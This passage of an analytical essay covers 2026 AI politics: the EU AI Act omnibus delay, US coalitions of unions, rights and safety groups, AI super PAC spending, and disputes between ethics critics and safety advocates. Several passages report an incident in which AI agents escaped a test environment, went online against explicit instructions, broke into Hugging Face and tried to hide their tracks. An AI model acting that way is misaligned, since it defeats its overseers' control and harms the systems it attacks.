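Politicians also gave economic reasons for the delay, unrelated to standards. "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act," Arba Kokalari, one of the two lead negotiators, told the European Parliament, adding that building technology companies in Europe had to become simpler. In the Council's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cypriot minister called the law a step towards a more competitive Europe. Late standards can justify postponing a rule that depends on them, but competitiveness better explains why legislators also weakened the training duty and removed information from a public database.

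American pressure is a less convincing explanation for the delay. The rules on general-purpose models mostly affect American companies, so a Commission trying to please Washington would have had more reason to postpone those.

The final dates no longer depend on whether the standards are ready. This gives companies the certainty that CCIA Europe asked for, but if the standards are late again in 2027, the same case for delay can be made.

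### What else changed

The 2024 Act required vendors that exempt their own systems from the high-risk category to register that decision in a public database. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement, but Parliament and the Council refused. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), however, they removed from the public entry the countries where the system is available and the vendor's reasons for exempting it. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but researchers and journalists cannot.

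Since February 2025, the AI Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Companies now only have to take measures that support this literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. ECNL warns that officials without training may not dare to overrule software that allocates welfare or predicts crime. The Act relies on human oversight in those settings, so the change may matter more than its place in the list of savings suggests.

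The Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI built into industrial machines. Instead, the Commission must write comparable health and safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The German government and industry had pressed hard for this change. EDRi objects that machinery law was designed to prevent injuries and does little to protect workers whose machines monitor them or set their pace.

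The omnibus lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in any AI system when this is strictly necessary. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. EDRi and ECNL opposed the change because they feared that sensitive data would become a routine part of AI development, although a company can hardly check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. They also had reason to doubt the change's value, since the new clause does "not create any obligation" to look for bias. The permission already applies, but high-risk providers' duty to look for bias does not apply until December 2027.

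Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools built for the purpose and those whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions. *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement by the consumer organisation BEUC, welcomes the ban as an overdue response to the scandal over Grok, the xAI chatbot that people used to make thousands of such images of women and children. EDRi's coalition accepted that the harm was severe, but thought that legislators had drafted the ban too hastily and that it might cover lawful adult material. The coalition also complained that legislators had left emotion recognition legal in policing and migration.

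### Too much for rights groups, too little for business

EDRi wrote its paper with AlgorithmWatch, ECNL, Access Now, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and three other groups. They asked Parliament to reject the omnibus outright, mainly because legislators had reopened the Act before its most important rules had begun to apply. The groups argued that if companies can get a law reopened whenever they dislike a rule, the period before it applies becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". They also complained that the Commission had held "reality check" meetings mainly with industry and had not used the advisory forum the Act provides for.

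Colorado's experience lends this warning some support, since its legislators also postponed their law before replacing it with a weaker one. The EU has kept its high-risk requirements, so the comparison shows only that they could be weakened later. BEUC was glad that stricter rules on credit scoring and insurance had survived, but it also thought the deal left room for further deregulation.

Instead of a delay, the groups proposed giving companies guidance and authorities more money. That was good advice in 2024 and 2025, but by June 2026 it was too late for these measures to work before the deadline. Rejecting the omnibus would have brought the rules into force within weeks, without the standards and, in many countries, without a working authority. Some companies would have spent money on the wrong preparations, and others would have gambled that nobody would inspect them.

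Euronews (2025) reported that Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, had called the proposal a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy. He warned that a biased model might deny people loans without their knowledge. Several groups now worry more about the other half of the Commission's package, which would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. ECNL fears that if companies can more easily claim their data are not personal, they will also be able to claim they are not profiling anyone and escape some of the AI Act's rules.

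People who wanted fewer rules were not satisfied either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU delayed what she regards as excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them. She is right that a company that found those demands unreasonable in 2026 will face most of them unchanged in December 2027. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that businesses told Politico the EU's wider simplification drive was too slow and too complicated. Their complaints covered chemicals, energy and other sectors as well as AI.

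### Did safety advocates gain what ethics critics lost?

The rules on models did go ahead. The omnibus amends only one paragraph in the articles that deal with them, on how the Commission assesses voluntary codes of practice. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the Commission's statement that developers of the most advanced models must deal with risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Commission can now demand documents, examine the models and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over such models.

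The exemptions for older technology differ in the same way. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whereas a private employer's old hiring software may never have to.

But ethics critics also had a stake in the model rules. Gebru and other critics had asked for them in 2023 alongside safety advocates, and the transparency and copyright duties they gained are now in force. The Commission's list of risks for the largest models includes threats to fundamental rights. The bans on social scoring and on exploiting vulnerable people also became enforceable in August. The delay affects physical safety as well as discrimination, since it covers medical devices, toys and parts of critical infrastructure.

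Legislators also had a simpler reason to treat the two sets of rules differently. The duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied for a year, and developers could follow an existing code of practice. Most of the large developers had signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The high-risk rules affect far more companies, many of them European manufacturers and small firms, and depended on unfinished standards. None of the reasons published by the Commission or industry relies on a view about extinction.

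None of this helps the rejected applicant. She can't learn from a summary of a language model's training data whether an employer's ranking was fair, and the duty to address threats to fundamental rights covers only the largest models. Her CV may have gone through a simple statistical program that the model rules don't cover. The contrast in dates therefore accurately reflects who has to wait, but not what legislators were trying to do.

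Enforcement may widen the gap. In July 2026, days before the Commission's new powers began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use those powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wanted the Commission's AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, because only about 35 of its staff worked on enforcement. That is sensible for catastrophic risk, but the omnibus also put the same office in charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own model. For example, the AI Office will have to check any hiring tool based on Gemini that Google puts on the market from December 2027. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

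## The coalitions of 2026: labour, rights and safety groups against the accelerationists

By 2026, American ethics critics and safety advocates both opposed the administration, which wanted few AI rules, and the investors who were spending heavily to elect a Congress that would pass few. Unions, consumer groups and safety organisations began to sign the same documents and oppose the same candidates. But most of the best-known ethics bodies did not sign, and discrimination hardly appears in the documents' demands.

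### One ban, two justifications

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, leaders of the American left, released the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would have banned the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed further laws. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, those laws had to ensure that AI is "safe and effective", redistribute its economic gains, and stop it from raising electricity and other utility prices. The bill also included extensive export controls, because AI development might otherwise move to countries with weaker rules.

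The bill had almost no chance of passing, and its sponsors did not define "safe" or "effective", so it was unclear what would end the ban. Nat Purser, quoted in Transformer, called it a "progressive policy grab bag" that applied one unwieldy remedy to many separate problems. A halt to construction might slow the training of larger models and spare some towns higher electricity prices, but a biased hiring tool could keep running in existing data centres.

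Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill. He had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Some ethics critics attacked him for adopting such views about extinction. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but applied it to immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

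Two sponsors can support a bill for different reasons without conflict until somebody offers a compromise. If Congress had offered to tax data centres and compensate households for higher bills, but left companies to test their own models, it would have met several of Ocasio-Cortez's concerns and done nothing about the risk of extinction. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article on the bill, expected such trade-offs to go against safety advocates, whose concerns were "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He cited the commentator Anton Leicht, who had said that labour and environmental groups have bigger lobbies and more voters behind them.

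### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried to build a broader alliance. In the institute's press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) describes several workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans. At that meeting, faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations agreed on 33 principles, which they published on 4 March.

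*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It also calls for off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. The declaration opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts and "undue influence" by companies over the rules that govern them.

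The lines on monopolies, regulatory capture and personal data could have come from ethics critics in 2023. But the text doesn't mention discrimination, policing, surveillance, AI's environmental costs or extinction. Leaving these topics out probably helped the organisers win support from people who disagree about them. The text can appeal to a union official who dismisses extinction risk but wants an off-switch, and to a conservative who dislikes civil-rights law but wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause.

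By May about 300 organisations had signed. The total means little, since many are tiny companies, and the list includes a travel website and a Norwegian secondary school. The first 48 names include most of the established organisations, and they fall roughly into these groups, though some would fit more than one:

| Type of organisation | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety groups | 12 | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI, Encode |
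| Consumer, democracy and progressive groups | 10 | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Demand Progress Education Fund |
| Digital-policy and technology-ethics groups | 6 | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Center for Humane Technology |
| Parents' and youth groups | 5 | Parents RISE!, Design It For Us |
| Faith and family groups | 4 | Institute for Family Studies, Congress of Christian Leaders |
| Labour | 3 | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA |
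| Others | 8 | The B Team, Fathom |

Only three of the groups are labour bodies, but they are important because the AFL-CIO is the main federation of American unions and the other two also have large memberships. Among the digital-policy groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy is probably closest to the ethics critics, since it promotes fairness, inclusion and accountability.

The list of organisations does not include the AI Now Institute, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League, EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the American Civil Liberties Union. Some of them may have objected to the ban on superintelligence, or to signing beside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Others may not have been invited. The text also leaves out discrimination, which would have made it hard for a civil-rights group to adopt as its programme.

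Meredith Whittaker signed as an individual, on the same list as Bannon, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Her signature shows that one of the fiercest critics of 2023 was willing to join safety advocates in supporting a ban they wanted. The text does not require signatories to fear extinction, which she had called a ghost story, so her signature is not evidence that she now does.

The organisers also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a safety group that signed the declaration, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. People can support a precaution without often thinking about the danger, but the findings suggest that a candidate would gain more votes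 by talking about jobs than about existential risk.

### Each side signs the other's letters

Two letters to Congress went further than the declaration. In spring 2026, forty organisations, led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three others, warned that employers' use of AI could weaken workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute added its name to this letter about present harms in May, after the organisers had delivered it.

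In September consumer and democracy groups in turn joined safety groups in signing a letter that refers to "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published it on the 16th (ARI, 2026). Its twenty organisational signatories include Public Citizen, Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Knowledge, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and broken into computer systems. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states go further.

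In 2023, few consumer groups would have signed a statement containing the word "existential". The summer's incidents had evidently persuaded some of them, or had at least made the word less embarrassing. *Tell Congress*, a petition from the youth group Design It For Us, used similar arguments to call for embedded auditors and a government power to block dangerous models. The September letter, however, does not ask for any rule on hiring, lending or policing. Hashim had feared in the spring that a broad coalition would drop safety from its demands, but this letter dropped discrimination instead. The letter's most useful demand for ethics critics is the one about states, because it would protect laws on discrimination as well as laws on safety.

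### Guardrails Action's warning to candidates

In October the coalition turned to the elections. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which Guardrails Action asked politicians to commit to safety regulations and warned those who refused of "active, mobilized opposition". Ethics critics had spent 2023 contesting the word "safety", and progressive groups were now using it for their own demands.

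The same day, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with nearly the same name and evidently part of the same operation, announced its first general-election advertisements. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with candidates.) According to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026), the Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched the super PAC in June with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) also lists AI safety researchers among the super PAC's backers.

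Blavity reported that Thomas described the aim as stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector. That goal concerns power more than bias or extinction, which may be why it suits a mixed group. Ethics critics have long objected to the power of large technology companies. Safety researchers who think those companies are racing towards something they cannot control have a similar reason to restrain them, and so do unions facing employers who want to automate their members' jobs.

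Guardrails Alliance planned to spend $1.2 million against two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez in California. The accelerationists' main election fund supported all three, according to Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026).

### The money from AI companies

That fund, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. By October it had raised more than $140 million, Curi reported, although Brockman had recently withdrawn a $25 million donation under pressure from technology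 workers. A separate group with David Sacks's blessing, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans.

Safety advocates had money too, much of it from people in the same industry. Axios reported in June that Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, said it had raised $80 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million in February. The network favours stronger safeguards and opposes a federal freeze on state laws unless Congress provides adequate protections.

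| Network | Main backers | Aim | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | Light rules, with federal law overriding state laws | More than $140 million raised by October |
| Public First | Anthropic and other donors | Stronger safeguards | More than $80 million raised by June |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, unions, parents | Stronger AI rules | About $5 million at its launch |

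The two larger networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state law on advanced models and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Fortune (2026) reported that super PACs on the safety side spent $19 million supporting him in the June Democratic primary, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the companies on election night.

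Elsewhere, safety money went to candidates running against progressives. Transformer reported that safety advocates and progressives had clashed in primaries in North Carolina and California. A reader who wanted the two camps to cooperate commented under the article that well-informed progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" because it had helped defeat Nida Allam, a progressive candidate. The same reader said they knew progressives who had liked Bores while OpenAI's side was attacking him but became neutral once Anthropic's side was paying for his campaign. This is anecdotal, but it makes sense that a voter who distrusts AI companies would be suspicious of a candidate backed by one.

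In July Public First announced a $15 million effort to build support among conservatives, three times what Guardrails Alliance had at its launch (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Public First also ran advertisements for the Republican Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, because he seemed to oppose overriding state AI laws. Leading the Future had also funded a group supporting Donalds (WYSU, 2026). Supporting Republicans makes sense for an organisation that works only on AI, since it needs Republican votes in Congress, but a union or civil-rights group has to consider what the same politicians would do about wages, policing and voting.

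### Are safety groups too close to the companies?

Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. The charge has some basis, since many safety researchers have worked at the leading laboratories, and Anthropic's early investors included two of the safety movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. The safety researcher Daniel Filan raised the same problem in a survey of experts that Transformer describes, saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

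Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became one of its critics, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates' warnings are not meant to help the laboratories. But he conceded "a real risk" that many advocates are "too cozy with AI companies" and hesitate to propose anything that would hurt those companies too much. Anthropic replied that effective governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated to the Public First nonprofit on the condition that the money not be used on elections. That condition is weaker than it seems, because donations for a nonprofit's other work let it spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

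The charge fits some safety groups much better than others. MIRI and Pause AI want to stop the development that Anthropic's business depends on, and the September letter says that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained instead that the money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers either embraced AI safety or, like the Trump administration, pushed back against it. She thought this weakened the response to AI's effects on civil rights when those effects needed more attention. Her organisation had signed the Pro-Human declaration, so she was not objecting to cooperation as such.

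Safety advocates disagreed about whether to seek such allies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that their cause could never match the industry's money and influence unless it joined with larger constituencies. He regards protests about jobs, surveillance and children as responses to the same underlying problem, the unaccountable power of a few executives. Leicht fears that so broad a movement would end up dropping extinction risk, and that popular demands such as a halt to data centres make poor policy. McCoy seems right about Congress, where a few experts are easy to ignore. But the return of extinction risk in September owed more to the summer's incidents than to coalition-building, so it does not show which of them is right.

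### What the midterms showed

By September several likely Democratic candidates for president were talking about catastrophic risk, while Trump called the warnings a "HOAX". Colvin (2026) reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* that Gavin Newsom had ordered faster implementation of a California law that called for independent oversight and "kill switches". Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which also had a shutdown requirement. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors in the laboratories and an international treaty.

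Democrats won control of Congress in November, and anger over data centres helped them in key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Among competitive general-election races, Leading the Future bet most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won.

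Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In Colorado, the Democrat Manny Rutinel beat a Republican whom the group had spent $600,000 opposing. But Stan also reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. In Alabama, Public First had put $960,000 into the primary campaign of the Republican Rhett Marques, who then lost to the sitting Democrat (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

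The election was a weaker test of AI money than the headlines suggested. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reported that $170 million of the $250 million spent by cryptocurrency and AI groups came from cryptocurrency. A week before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had shifted its spending to safe seats and finished with more than $20 million unspent. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, regardless of what voters think of AI.

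Guardrails Alliance did well on election night for a small organisation. It spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had helped win her primary, and she lost. Jimmy Gomez also lost, to a democratic socialist, in a race where both candidates were on the left and AI money had become an issue.

The progressive group Make the Road Action canvassed in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Nevada. Two of its members, Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, heard most about electricity bills, lost jobs and the use of surveillance technology in immigration enforcement. Their In These Times article, *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, credits the Democrat Will Lawrence's victory in a Michigan swing district to a platform that addressed both job losses and AI safety. They want the new Congress to question AI executives about safety failures and surveillance,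 create public oversight with real enforcement, guarantee jobs for workers displaced by AI, and tax AI companies. Trump can veto any such law until January 2029.

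## Whether ethics critics regretted their stance, and whether they had reason to

Timnit Gebru had not changed her mind about extinction warnings by November 2026, even though unions and consumer groups had spent much of that year campaigning alongside safety advocates, and AI models had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an interview released by the podcast The Nerd Reich two days after the midterms, she described the latest warnings as "same old, same old, basically, with more money".

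Gebru thinks the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right billionaires control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether the real existential risk was climate change, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She also told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger ahead of their stock-market listings and were now using it as an excuse not to list. Both claims could be true at different times. But if listing and not listing both count as signs of self-interest, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against her theory.

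### Little sign of regret

A single news search found no prominent ethics critic who has said they attacked the wrong people, although the deregulation of 2025 and 2026 gave them an obvious occasion to do so. The search would have missed a remark in a lecture or a private conversation. But Gebru, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute DAIR, have spoken publicly about extinction risk since the deregulation began, and they rejected it as firmly as before.

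The reproach has come mostly from others on the left. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips challenged the idea of "criti-hype", technology scholar Lee Vinsel's 2021 term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Phillips named Bender and Hanna as perhaps the most vocal people applying the idea to AI. He granted that history supported them, since earlier predictions of doom from overpopulation, the Y2K bug and runaway nanotechnology had come to nothing. But past false alarms don't rule out a real one, so each warning needs to be checked. That is enough for Phillips's argument, though it doesn't show that the warnings about AI are true.

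Nathan Robinson of Current Affairs moved toward the safety advocates' position without fully adopting it. In 2024 he gave up the view that AI's power was mostly hype, and his magazine backed SB 1047. But Jacobin reports that in September 2026 he was "still confused" about how AI could kill literally everyone, and asked what the mechanism would be.

### AI Now's account of what went wrong

The fullest retrospective from an ethics organisation came from the AI Now Institute in 2025. The institute blames the safety agenda for part of the defeat. It argues that in 2023, concern about extinction often overshadowed the harms companies were already causing, and drew attention away from passing new rules and enforcing existing laws. Their strong interest in extinction also brought philanthropists and governments closer to the industry, it says. Governments needed the companies' models and expertise,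 so nearly everything they did in the name of safety was voluntary and led by industry. The institute cites the British and American safety institutes, which worked on testing standards with firms such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies training data and model evaluations.

When California then proposed a binding rule, SB 1047, large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might", although the AI Now Institute considered the bill narrow. Fifteen months after Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential, OpenAI started lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. The battle "opened the floodgates for pitting regulation against innovation", and Trump's return completed the shift. By spring 2025, a new Californian bill, SB 813, was gaining support. It would have let AI companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate to protect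 themselves when people sued them.

Much of this argument is right, particularly about how quickly companies lost their enthusiasm for rules, but its link between concern about extinction and voluntary oversight is weak. The Future of Life Institute asked the EU for mandatory outside assessments in 2023, and safety groups sponsored SB 1047. Governments chose voluntary testing because it was quick and needed no legislation, and the companies liked it. A government that cared only about discrimination could have made the same choice, as France did in Paris when it offered coalitions and observatories instead of obligations.

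The AI Now Institute's account also contains a better argument for regret than the institute seems to have noticed. If the defeat of SB 1047, a safety bill, led to wider opposition to regulation, then people who wanted other regulation had a stake in that bill. The institute lists Republican attacks on the bill's allies among the setbacks that changed the political situation, but it does not say whether ethics groups should have fought harder for the bill before its defeat.

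### Sanders and the "enemy of my enemy"

Bernie Sanders was an awkward case for these critics because he agreed with them about labour, privacy and corporate power but had also come to believe in extinction risk. *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney, 2025), published that December in the newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast, attacked him after he wrote in the Guardian about AI's existential dangers. By March 2026 Gebru had written on her own account that "Bernie's job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic", in response to a Sanders video about privacy, which she called a real problem. Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026) describes another post, from 12 May, in which she apparently argued that calling AI either a god or a devil advertises the companies. That page reads like a machine-generated summary, so it is a poor guide to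 her wording, but she had made the argument before.

Bender and Hanna discussed Sanders for an hour on 4 May, a few days after he hosted a panel with Max Tegmark and other researchers. Their guest on the episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), was Maréchal, a policy director at Northeastern University who had worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology. Much of the episode is mockery, but it contains three serious objections.

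On responsibility, Nathalie Maréchal noticed that the panel placed the danger in the machine, whereas "the problem here is people", meaning those who build, deploy and profit from it. Hanna added that whoever connects software to a critical system has made a decision and should answer for it. Safety advocates could accept nearly all of this. A developer whose model escapes is as responsible as a landlord whose software discriminates, and SB 1047 would have made developers liable.

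Bender objected that nuclear treaties bind governments to limit their own actions, while an AI treaty would have to cover private companies. The difficulty is real but familiar. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires governments to police private chemical plants.

Maréchal's third point was that Sanders, who opposes the technology industry, had concluded that effective altruists were his friends because they were quarrelling with the industry's right wing. She called this the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy" and said that far too many people in Washington were falling for it, partly because effective altruists were paying for fellowships, think tanks and primary campaigns. Bender agreed that neither side represented most people's interests.

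Maréchal was right that two groups with a common opponent may share nothing else. She also had a fair point about money, because campaign groups funded by safety donors had helped defeat a progressive candidate that spring. But groups with different philosophies can still form a coalition around a common demand. Some of the country's largest unions had signed the Pro-Human declaration with Tegmark's institute two months earlier. Maréchal had been impressed by the union leaders at another Sanders event, so people whose judgment she trusted on labour had already accepted a similar alliance.

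The discussion was less careful about the technology. Maréchal claimed an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the fears were crazy, but no such consensus exists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists, hold those fears, as she and her hosts knew. Bender described AI agents as text generators connected to other software, which results in "random actions". Two months later, according to Jacobin, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, went online against explicit instructions, worked together to break into Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. Those actions were not random, though they were also far from causing human extinction.

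### The slowdown calls of September 2026

The debate became much louder after that incident. Franzen (2026) recounts the events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing the most advanced AI. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, given what was happening with safety.

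Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, that the proposal in Amodei's essay would let the largest AI firms coordinate openly to slow down. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already seemed to be setting up a body to write their own standards. They called this "cartelization" and suspected that the real reason for it was financial, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money very fast.

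A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they produce so that they all earn more. The theory fits AI fairly well. A company that slows down alone saves money on training but loses customers to a rival with a better model. If all the leading companies slow down together, they save the money without losing customers to each other. Competition law normally forbids such agreements, which is why the companies would want permission. A standards body run by three firms could easily set requirements that a fourth cannot afford.

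None of that shows that the danger is invented. An agreement can both lower a real risk and raise profits, and Amodei could sincerely want both. The important question is who would set and enforce the pace. Safety groups outside the companies saw this too. Their coalition's letter asking Congress for binding standards came out the day after the Prospect article, so the two camps were taking the same position on self-regulation that week.

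The critics soon had better evidence for their suspicion. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended. Two days later Gebru said the executives were advertising their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable systems. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She thought the companies wanted to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law.

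The reporter Amrith Ramkumar noted in an interview on TPT, a public television station, that David Sacks was still making the same charge against companies like Anthropic. Ethics critics and accelerationists were therefore both still using the argument they had shared in 2023, even after three years in which accelerationists had used their influence against rules that ethics critics wanted.

Wimbish and Dayen also asked in their subtitle why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". That is often good advice for fraud, discrimination and faulty products, provided someone enforces the laws. It works less well for the incident that started the panic, because computer-crime laws usually punish people who intend to break in, and OpenAI had told its agents to stay offline.

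### Critics who cooperate selectively

Some people on the ethics side have kept their doubts about extinction and worked with safety advocates anyway. Meredith Whittaker's signature on the Pro-Human declaration is the clearest case. Gary Marcus, who is only partly in this camp, had supported SB 1047. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. He also defended Coxon against people spreading lies about his career, and said that some of what Coxon had revealed was true. Few others that month judged Coxon's credibility separately from the extinction forecast, as Marcus did.

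Alondra Nelson had told the Paris dinner guests in 2025 that safety and progress do not conflict. In February 2026 she was interviewed on a Canadian podcast, in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026). The host had joined the Canadian government's AI strategy task force, where only four of the thirty members concentrated on safety and the rest had come to talk about growth. He introduced Nelson's AI Bill of Rights, a document about discrimination, privacy and human review, as an answer to how to make AI safe. That framing is the host's, but with so few task force members focused on safety, the distinction between ethics and safety evidently seemed less important to him than it had to many people in 2023.

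### The warning of August 2024

Arnold and Toner (2024) argued in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* that the quarrel helped industry. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board. They blamed both camps, saying that ethics critics dismissed fears of extinction as shoddy or cynical and that many safety advocates treated existing harms as trivial. By attacking each other, they argued, the two camps were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists" while dozens of AI bills stalled in Congress.

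They did not ask either side to change its beliefs. They looked for policies that each could support for its own reasons, which might work roughly like this:

| Policy | Use to ethics critics | Use to safety advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More technical staff in government | Investigating biased software | Examining the most advanced models |
| Independent audits | Checking tools that judge people | Checking for dangerous abilities |
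| A public system for tracking incidents | Evidence of harm already done | Early signs of how stronger models may fail |
| Disclosure of training data and test results | Finding the source of unfair results | Warning of new risks |
| Clear liability for developers | Compensation for victims | A financial reason not to release a dangerous model |

They also wanted funding for better ways to measure what AI can do, since companies could pick the most flattering test results. On audits, they suggested that federal agencies buy certain AI systems only if an outside auditor had certified them.

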